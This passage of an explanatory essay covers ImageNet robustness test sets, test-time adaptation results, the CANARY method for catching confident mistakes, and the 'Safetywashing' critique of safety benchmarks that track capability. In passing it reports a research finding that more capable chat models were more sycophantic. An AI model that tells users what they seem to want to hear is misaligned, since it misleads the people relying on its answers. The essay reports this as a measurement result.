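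The choice of test determines which company appears to have the more robust model. ALIGN leads under natural shifts and Noisy Student under artificial ones. CLIP also keeps a smaller share of its accuracy under artificial shifts than the Vision Transformer does. A paper that reports only natural shifts therefore shows caption-trained models, such as ALIGN and CLIP, at their best.

The missing results don't show that the companies hid bad scores. ImageNet-C takes much longer to run, its usual score needs an explanation, and a company making an argument about unusual photographs and drawings has reason to focus on those. Feuer and colleagues add that some artificially altered pictures are very hard even for people. But CLIP's 67.6% is a good reason to want the results for ALIGN and BASIC.

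The high shares of accuracy kept under natural shifts may also be inflated. If Feuer and colleagues divided by accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, as their table suggests, ImageNet-R would raise the average for CLIP-like models for the reason given above. CLIP would appear to keep well over 100% of its accuracy on ImageNet-R. The lead over SEER is too large to dismiss for this reason alone, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

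The survey shows that by 2022 natural-shift results were common enough for outsiders to compare several companies' models from published figures, which they could not do for ImageNet-C. It cannot show which test sets Google, Meta and OpenAI reported with their later vision models, and company practice may have changed since then.

### Work on adaptation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the sets heavily, and timm's maintainers still support them. On 31 October 2025, Hugging Face announced updated results for ImageNet and its shifted variants, which the maintainers had checked across several versions of the software.

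Some papers now treat the variants as a single group. In the abstract of *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models*, Modi, Pathak and colleagues (2026) report a gain of 9.8% for a CLIP model on "OOD ImageNet" (out-of-distribution ImageNet). They expect readers to recognise the phrase without a list of datasets.

The method trains a small new network for each test picture, using signals from CLIP's inner layers, and resets it before the next one. It needs only one pass through CLIP per picture, whereas TPT and similar methods process many altered copies of each picture. The gain shrank to 5.7% with a larger CLIP model, so the method may help less as models improve.

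An average over the variants can hide serious failures. The table shows accuracy for one CLIP model without adaptation and with four of the methods Huang and colleagues tested.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.7% | 47.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% | 25.5% |
| TPS | 70.3% | 58.4% | 79.3% | 50.3% | 27.4% |
| BATCLIP | 66.9% | 48.6% | 76.0% | 44.3% | 30.9% |
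| R-TPT | 68.7% | 53.1% | 76.2% | 46.4% | 4.5% |
| BCA | 68.1% | 56.1% | 75.3% | 35.8% | 3.9% |

R-TPT improved accuracy on the other four sets shown, but its accuracy collapsed on ImageNet-C, even though it was designed to resist adversarial attacks. BCA, which continually updates its estimates of what each class looks like and how common it is, had the same problem and also lost ten points on sketches. Different settings might have prevented the collapse on ImageNet-C, but a user who looked only at results on natural shifts would have had no warning of it.

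BATCLIP showed the opposite pattern, doing best of the four on ImageNet-C but about the same as the unadapted model on ImageNet-A and slightly worse on sketches. These results are a practical reason to report ImageNet-C alongside the natural sets, even though it takes longer to run.

Fan and colleagues call ImageNet-C by itself the classical setting for work on mixed shifts, but argue that it covers too narrow a range of pictures. Their benchmark "potpourri" mixes images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch in one stream, so that a model cannot adapt to a single kind of shift. A second version, "potpourri+", adds ordinary ImageNet pictures to test whether the model forgets how to handle them.

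The mixture is harder for adaptation methods to exploit than a long run of foggy pictures, but it may not be realistic, since few deployed systems receive sketches, tattoos and snowy photographs in quick succession. I would treat it as a stress test for those methods, and ImageNet-C as the better guide for a camera that faces one condition at a time.

### Testing whether a model knows when it is wrong

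The sets also have a use besides measuring accuracy. Many deployed systems accept confident answers automatically and send doubtful ones to a person, so the dangerous pictures for these systems are those that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) try to catch these mistakes. The usual warning sign is low confidence, measured by the highest class probability. They point out that this reduces everything the network has computed about a picture to one number. In one common vision transformer, the last layer before the answer describes each picture with 768 numbers, and small changes to those numbers in most directions leave the highest probability almost unchanged.

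Their method, CANARY, adds a second signal in four steps:

1. Take the network's internal description of the picture and remove the 512 directions in which descriptions of correctly classified training pictures vary most. Much of what remains has little to do with telling the classes apart.
2. Measure how far this remainder is from those of training pictures that the network correctly assigned to the class it has now predicted. The distance is to the 100th nearest of them.
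3. Convert the distance and the ordinary confidence into percentiles, using validation pictures that the network got right.
4. Combine the two percentiles and flag pictures with a low total.

If $s_m$ is the percentile for confidence and $s_r$ the one for the distance, the combined score is

$$S=w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r$$

The researchers set the weight *w* using ordinary validation images, so they don't need shifted ones. An image can now look suspicious even if the network is confident, because its internal representation in the network is unlike those of the images the network usually gets right in that class.

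To judge the score, Shin and Kim gradually accept more pictures, starting with those that look safest, and record the error rate among the accepted ones. They average this error over all possible cut-offs and subtract the best average that any ordering could achieve for a network of that accuracy, so a perfect ordering gives zero. Without the subtraction, a more accurate network would get a better result just by making fewer mistakes, the same problem that effective robustness is meant to solve for accuracy.

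CANARY matched or improved on plain confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, and the three losses were tiny. Most of these combinations are probably ImageNet-C conditions, since five networks, each tested on 75 corruption settings plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, would give exactly 385. The count is therefore better evidence of consistency across synthetic corruptions than across natural shifts, although the largest gains came on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

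The benefit also depends on how good the ordinary confidence signal already is. Shin and Kim compared two versions of the same vision transformer, and CANARY improved the one with the weaker signal by 0.42 percentage points and the other by 0.08. It is a low-overhead safeguard with little risk of harm, but it changes very little for a network whose confidence signal is already good.

### How much room is left

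ImageNet-A has the least room for improvement in some respects, because a 2020 revision of the Noisy Student paper already reported 83.7% accuracy. Later scores can be judged against two rough limits. Well-prepared people are estimated to score about 90%, and Li and colleagues removed 1.7% of the pictures as unsuitable. Models could therefore score far above 90%, but differences between models near 98% would probably reflect the labels as much as the models' ability.

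ImageNet-R has no comparably clear limit, partly because some of its breeds of dog must be hard to separate in a cartoon.

Some models, including the CLIP model that Huang and colleagues tested, could still improve a great deal on ImageNet-C. Part of their remaining error is unavoidable, since the strongest corruptions can remove the information needed to name an object. It is hard to tell how much without a human score from the set's makers.

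No public leaderboard shows which model holds the current record on all three sets. The original ImageNet-C leaderboard is limited to ResNet-50s, and timm lists only models with public weights and the standard 1,000 ImageNet outputs. Both exclude private models and models that classify images by comparing them with sentences.

There is also no clear evidence that developers of the latest general-purpose multimodal models report results on these sets. Such models answer in free text, so testers would have to decide how to present 1,000 class names and whether "sheepdog" counts as correct when the label is a particular breed. Those choices could easily change the score by more than the differences researchers want to measure.

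## Robustness scores, general capability and the charge of safetywashing

A company that reports a higher robustness score may lead readers to think its new model is safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safetywashing* that this impression can be false. If a score rises whenever a model becomes more capable in general, a company can train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

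Two of the paper's twelve authors, Hendrycks and Basart, had helped build the ImageNet sets. Hendrycks contributed the paper's idea and made the main decisions about its presentation, and Basart was joint first author. The group found that ImageNet-A ranks standard models almost exactly as ordinary ImageNet does, but did not test ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R.

### A single number for capability

Ren and colleagues first needed a measure of general capability. For language models they built one in three steps:

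1. Run 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescale the scores so that each test has the same average and spread.
2. Find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
3. Use each model's weighted sum as its capability score.

In symbols, the score of model *i* is

$$\mathrm{cap}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12} v_j\,B_{ij}$$

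where $B_{ij}$ is the model's rescaled score on test *j* and $v_j$ is the weight of that test. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Llama-3 70B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.58, and the smallest model in the pool scored −7.56.

They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, after reversing some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They treated any correlation below 0.4 as low. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815, and the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other.

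About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. The correlation was 0.812 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It was −0.668 for a test of sycophancy, the habit of giving users the answer they seem to want, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

For vision models, the researchers measured capability only by ImageNet accuracy. The ImageNet-A result is therefore narrower than the language results, which use a capability score combining 12 different tasks. ImageNet and ImageNet-A share classes, and both test whether a model can name the object in a photograph. A high correlation between them is unsurprising, and it does not show whether ImageNet-A tracks other visual abilities, such as reading or counting.

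### Results for robustness tests

The table gives the correlations for robustness. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a chat model help with something harmful that it would normally refuse.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | 0.979 |
| PGD on ImageNet | Pixel changes computed to fool the network | −0.418 |
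| ANLI | Questions chosen to fool language models of the time | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | Questions reworded to fool older language models | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same idea with stronger attacks | 0.458 |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreak prompts that people wrote | −0.314 |
| TAP | Jailbreak prompts that another model wrote | −0.428 |
| GCG | Strings of text that an algorithm optimised | −0.284 |

Ren and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-A and ANLI may have measured something distinct in earlier models but now mostly measure overall performance. Their experiment does not test the claim about earlier models, since they did not calculate separate correlations for older and newer models. But the claim is plausible for filtered tests, given how quickly SWAG scores rose.

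They also suggest that fixed tests are easier to use for safetywashing than attacks that adapt to the model. This fits the vision results, since ImageNet-A never changes and PGD computes new pixel changes for every network. It fits the language results less well, because the jailbreaks in their table are transfer attacks, developed on some models and reused on others. A more likely explanation of those results is that jailbreak tests depend on whether a model refuses, which developers train separately from its ability to answer.

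### The argument in four steps

*Safetywashing* covers many benchmarks, but its central argument applies directly to the ImageNet sets:

1. Scores on these tests rise with general capability.
2. Companies improve general capability anyway, because it is profitable.
3. A measure of safety progress should track improvements that would not otherwise happen.
4. A higher score is therefore not, by itself, an advance in safety.

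Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, had already argued for judging safety research this way. They imagine a researcher who modifies a model in two ways, producing one version that does better only on a safety test and another that does better on both the safety test and general capability. They count only the first as a clear gain, because a more capable system can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage, on its own or through misuse. They want researchers to measure a method's effect on general capability, for instance through ImageNet accuracy, as well as its effect on the safety score.

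### Correlation depends on which models are compared

There is good evidence that standard networks' scores on all three ImageNet sets rise with capability. Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2019 that accuracy on clean images explained most of the improvement on ImageNet-C from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues later found that standard models' accuracy on shifted test sets usually follows a linear trend with their ImageNet accuracy. But the relationship weakens when the comparison includes models with different training data. For example, OpenAI's best CLIP model scored far higher on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R than a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy.

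Ren and colleagues list only one CLIP model among the 63 networks they tested on ImageNet-A. A pool with many models trained on captions would probably give a correlation below 0.979. When Shi and colleagues pooled ImageNet and LAION models, ImageNet accuracy explained only about 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) studied 326 image classifiers and found that correlations often changed with the set of models tested. An earlier study had reported that networks more resistant to adversarial attack also cope better with corruptions. Hesse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the two kinds of robustness in a set of models similar to that study's, but no significant relationship across all 326.

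They measure robustness as the share of ordinary ImageNet accuracy that a model keeps. They use ImageNet-C for corruptions and combine ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three smaller sets for changes of style. The table shows how these shares changed when researchers altered the training data or method. Each row compares groups of similar networks.

| Change | Networks compared | ImageNet accuracy | Kept on ImageNet-C | Kept under changes of style |
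|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K added, convolutional networks | 14 | 82% → 84% | 67% → 71% | 60% → 60% |
| ImageNet-21K added, transformers | 16 | 81% → 84% | 69% → 75% | 61% → 69% |
| Captions in place of class labels | 24 | 81% → 74% | 62% → 60% | 56% → 100% |

With more labelled data, both kinds of network became more accurate and did better on ImageNet-C, but only the transformers did better under changes of style. The caption-trained models had lower accuracy but a much higher style score. ImageNet-R's shorter list of classes probably inflates that 100%, but the gap is too wide for this to explain all of the difference.

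These results don't refute the claim that robustness rises with capability, because CLIP may be more capable than a ResNet-101 in ways that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test. If researchers count success on sketches and unusual photographs as part of general capability, robustness rises with capability by definition.

A rank correlation also does not measure the size of the differences between scores. Suppose four models score 76%, 78%, 80% and 82% on ImageNet. The rank correlation with their scores on a second test is 1 whether those scores are 2%, 20%, 40% and 60% or 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.2% and 2.3%. A company could advertise a dramatic improvement only in the first case. Ren and colleagues therefore say that the tests most open to misuse have a high slope as well as a high correlation.

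A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post in which the researchers summarise the paper, found this confusing because the two numbers are related:

$$\text{slope}=r\times\frac{\text{spread of the safety scores}}{\text{spread of the capability scores}}$$

Here *r* is the ordinary correlation. The reader suggested reporting the correlation and the spread of safety scores separately, or using the slope alone. The slope alone seems more relevant, since safetywashing requires a score that rises a lot when capability rises a little. By that standard ImageNet-A is unusually open to misuse, because scores on it climb steeply for models better than ResNet-50.

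### Would the scores have risen anyway?

Hendrycks and Mazeika say that work on general capabilities is obviously not neglected, and progress on ImageNet-A supports them. Noisy Student's large gain on ImageNet-A came from a project whose main aim was to improve ImageNet accuracy.

But the tests may have influenced what researchers worked on. Ren and colleagues open their paper with the computer scientist David Patterson's remark that benchmarks "shape a field", and Hendrycks and Mazeika say that good benchmarks spur large research efforts. If that is true of ImageNet-C, some of the later progress happened because the test existed. A correlation across finished models cannot distinguish that progress from progress that would have happened anyway.

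The clearest cases of influence are the augmentation methods AugMix and DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues developed to improve robustness and judged partly by ImageNet-C. Combined, the two methods cut ResNet-50's mCE by about 30% without making it more accurate on clean images, so general capability cannot explain the improvement. *Safetywashing* cites the papers on both methods as examples of progress in safety that did not necessarily increase capability. ImageNet-C can therefore measure the kind of progress that Ren and colleagues want, as long as researchers compare versions of the same network.

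Robustness also may not keep rising with accuracy. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 network designs under standard training and under a modern recipe that ran for 600 epochs (passes through the training images). Average accuracy rose from 79% to 80% with the modern recipe, but the share of accuracy kept on ImageNet-C fell from 50% to 6%, and the share kept under changes of style fell from 52% to 31%. The drop on ImageNet-C is so large that another group should check it. If even a small part of it is real, developers have a reason to keep running the test, because without it they could miss that a more accurate model is worse in fog.

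### Safer systems and safety research

The third step of the argument, that a safety measure should track what would not otherwise improve, is mainly about how researchers should spend their time. If larger models will soon recognise pedestrians in snow anyway, a safety researcher may do more good by working on a problem that larger models will not solve. To the objection that safety researchers need more capable models to study some long-term problems, Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that other people will build those models, and that safety researchers have plenty of neglected problems to study in the meantime.

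This is sensible advice for allocating research effort. The argument supports the conclusion that the improvement was not an advance by safety research, but it does not show that the pedestrian detector is no safer. Someone who buys the detector cares how often it misses people, whatever caused the improvement. A car with better brakes is safer even if every manufacturer was going to improve its brakes that year.

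Ren and colleagues reply that greater capability brings other dangers. They tested language models on questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, reversing the score so that knowing less counted as safer. The correlations with capability were between −0.811 and −0.875. For a general-purpose chat model, an improvement in one safety property may therefore come with an increase in another risk. This argument is much weaker for a narrow image classifier, which does not gain hazardous knowledge by learning to recognise a dog in fog.

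The forum post also limits the charge to benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise. It excludes "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some level. A hospital that uses ImageNet-C to compare two classifiers for blurry scans is using it as a diagnostic. The post also describes the ideal training technique as one that ties as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that they improve with it automatically. By that standard, a correlation of 0.979 could be good news, because it would mean that the problem ImageNet-A represents is on its way to being solved and that researchers can move on.

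Whether the problem is solved well enough depends on the error rate. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines":

$$k=-\log_{10}(1-p)$$

where *p* is the probability of success. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four. Noisy Student's 83.7% on ImageNet-A is about 0.8 nines. The set could not confirm much more than 1.8 nines in any case, since about 1.7% of its photographs are unsuitable. For a system on which lives depend, the trouble with ImageNet-A is therefore less that it tracks capability than that it cannot distinguish a fairly reliable classifier from an extremely reliable one.

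### Subtracting capability from the score

If robustness scores reflect too much general capability, researchers could subtract its contribution, for example by measuring effective robustness. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep using such corrections, because early work on corruptions had already proposed a score that controls for capability, and later researchers moved away from it. They prefer tests designed to exclude capability.

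The worry about habits is fair, since relative mCE never became as common as mCE. But a model that guesses at random gets a perfect relative mCE, so researchers had a good reason not to rely on it.

For ImageNet-A, little may remain after subtracting what ImageNet accuracy predicts. A rank correlation of 0.979 means that ImageNet accuracy explains about 96% of the variation in rank among those 63 models. The remaining 4% could reflect robustness, similarity to ResNet-50, image size or chance. A model's position relative to the baseline is more informative on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment with AugMix put a ResNet-50 well above the baseline there, and the gain is easy to interpret because the method is known.

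Effective robustness to one distribution shift is a poor predictor of effective robustness to another, so a company claiming a general gain in robustness would have to show it on several kinds of shift.

### Worst-case attacks

Ren and colleagues say that general capability does not bring resistance to PGD attacks. Their correlation of −0.418 is weak evidence for this, because they calculated it on different networks from those they used for ImageNet-A. The networks in their PGD list are almost all adversarially trained. Of the 64 entries, 52 are versions of four designs, and most of these versions differ only in the type and strength of that training.

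Stronger adversarial training usually makes a network more resistant to attack but less accurate on clean images, so a pool of this kind will tend to show a negative correlation whether or not networks in general do. Hesse and colleagues found a positive correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness across their 326 models, though they measured robustness as the share of clean accuracy kept under attack, not as accuracy under attack. In a smaller group of 11 designs, they also found the usual trade-off: adversarial training raised that share from 12% to 52% and lowered clean accuracy from 82% to 74%.

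Both correlations can hold. Newer and more accurate designs may resist attacks slightly better, while adversarial training raises resistance but lowers accuracy within each design. The scores themselves are more useful for judging how close the problem is to a solution, which neither correlation shows. In the study by Hesse and colleagues, models kept on average only about 4% of their accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Nearly all the models that were not adversarially trained lost almost all their accuracy.

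In Google's results, Noisy Student raised EfficientNet-L2's accuracy on ImageNet-A by 34 points, but its accuracy under a PGD attack by only about three. This comparison on one network suggests that progress on unusual photographs leaves worst-case attacks largely unsolved, and it is much better evidence for that than the correlation of −0.418.

### Calibration

Ren and colleagues also looked at calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They found that the correlation between calibration and accuracy depends almost entirely on the formula used to measure calibration.

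| Calibration score | Correlation with accuracy, ImageNet | Correlation with accuracy, language test MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.985 | 0.955 |
| Root mean squared (RMS) calibration error | 0.152 | 0.201 |

Both scores start from the difference between confidence and accuracy. Let *c* be the confidence that the model reports, and *a(c)* the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. In a simplified form that counts each answer only as right or wrong, the Brier score is

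$$\mathrm{Brier}=\mathbb{E}\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\big]$$

The first term measures calibration, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second term gets small when the model is nearly always right. These three invented classifiers each report the same confidence on every image:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence | First term | Second term | Brier score | RMS error |
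|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| B | 95% | 80% | 0.0225 | 0.0475 | 0.0700 | 0.15 |
| C | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 | 0 |

Lower is better for both scores. B is badly calibrated and C is perfectly calibrated, but B has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. A company could therefore improve its Brier score just by training a more accurate model. The Brier score is still useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, where accuracy hardly changes.

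The correlation for RMS error is less consistently low than it appears in the table. Ren and colleagues say that the choice of dataset made no significant difference, but their correlation for chat models on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, is 0.479, which is above their own limit for a low correlation. On MMLU it was −0.082 after they rescaled the models' confidence with a standard correction.

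Hesse and colleagues report in one place that more accurate image classifiers have significantly lower calibration error, but elsewhere they omit accuracy from the list of properties significantly related to it. Their comparison of model types is clearer. The 24 models trained with captions had an average calibration error of 0.0337, nearly eight times the 0.0044 of similar networks trained with class labels. Caption training greatly improved results on drawings and other renditions but did not make the models' confidence more trustworthy, and ImageNet-R scores alone would not show this.

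### Low correlation is not proof of a good test

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability does little to show whether a benchmark is good. A test that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero and measure nothing. Later work on language models shows that this is easy to overlook when choosing safety tests by their correlations.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In one test, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly identified correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across 20. Across the same 20 models, the average of a model's performance on harmless and unsafe records correlated with MMLU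 at 0.71.

A model that called every record harmless would get a perfect result on the score with the lower correlation, so that score is not the better measure of safety. The official R-Judge score has the opposite weakness, since a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, ahead of five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. Researchers can find such flaws by examining how a score is calculated, but not from its correlation with capability.

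The same study shows that correlations from small pools of models are unreliable. Among seven models, those with better scores on R-Judge seemed to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64, but it vanished with 18 models. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

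Researchers can also check whether tests of the same property agree after adjusting for capability. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test after adjusting for two tests of knowledge, though the interval around this estimate is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test therefore seem to have something in common besides knowledge, presumably that both measure a model's willingness to help with harmful requests.

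*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) makes a larger comparison, covering 56 benchmarks. Tests with the same capability label tended to rank models in similar orders, while tests with the same safety label did not. If all safety tests measured only general capability, they should agree with each other much more. Because a safety label may cover several separate properties, the researchers do not conclude that the safety tests are badly made. The ImageNet sets had already shown that "robustness" covers several properties.

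Other recent evidence supports the claim in *Safetywashing* that capability does not improve every safety property. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined language models are to behave unsafely, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's most capable models at the time, had one of the worst safety scores. These results support the advice to study properties that do not improve automatically, but they are not evidence about image classifiers.

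### An invalid test or a misdescribed score

*Safetywashing* charges both that a benchmark does not measure safety and that a company describes its score misleadingly, and the two charges are easy to confuse. A benchmark's validity depends on how people use it, a point Wang and colleagues take from educational testing theory. ImageNet-A, for example, is a valid way to find photographs that older classifiers get wrong but a poor way to compare the robustness of modern networks that differ in accuracy.

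A company can also misdescribe a valid test. Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In the ambiguous version, the text does not contain the answer, and an unbiased model should answer that it is unknown. In the disambiguated version, which BBQ's designers included for comparison, the text does contain the answer, so the question largely tests reading comprehension. The correlation with capability was −0.373 for the ambiguous version and 0.768 for the disambiguated one. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported the disambiguated score as a safety result for its Gemma models.

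Ren and colleagues give no example of a company presenting a score on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R as evidence of safety. Google and OpenAI described their results for Noisy Student and CLIP as "robustness", the ordinary technical term. The link with safety came mostly from the academics who built the datasets. Ren and colleagues partly allow for this, since they also blame researchers who describe capability work as safety work to win grants, and readers who assume that anything by a well-known safety researcher is about safety.

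*Safetywashing* cites the CLIP paper for its claim that later work on corruptions shifted towards scores that track capability. The CLIP paper is an odd choice, because OpenAI's main comparison was between models with equal ImageNet accuracy, which is the kind of control that *Safetywashing* recommends. Noisy Student is a better example, since Google's abstract compared its robustness scores with those of a less accurate Facebook model.
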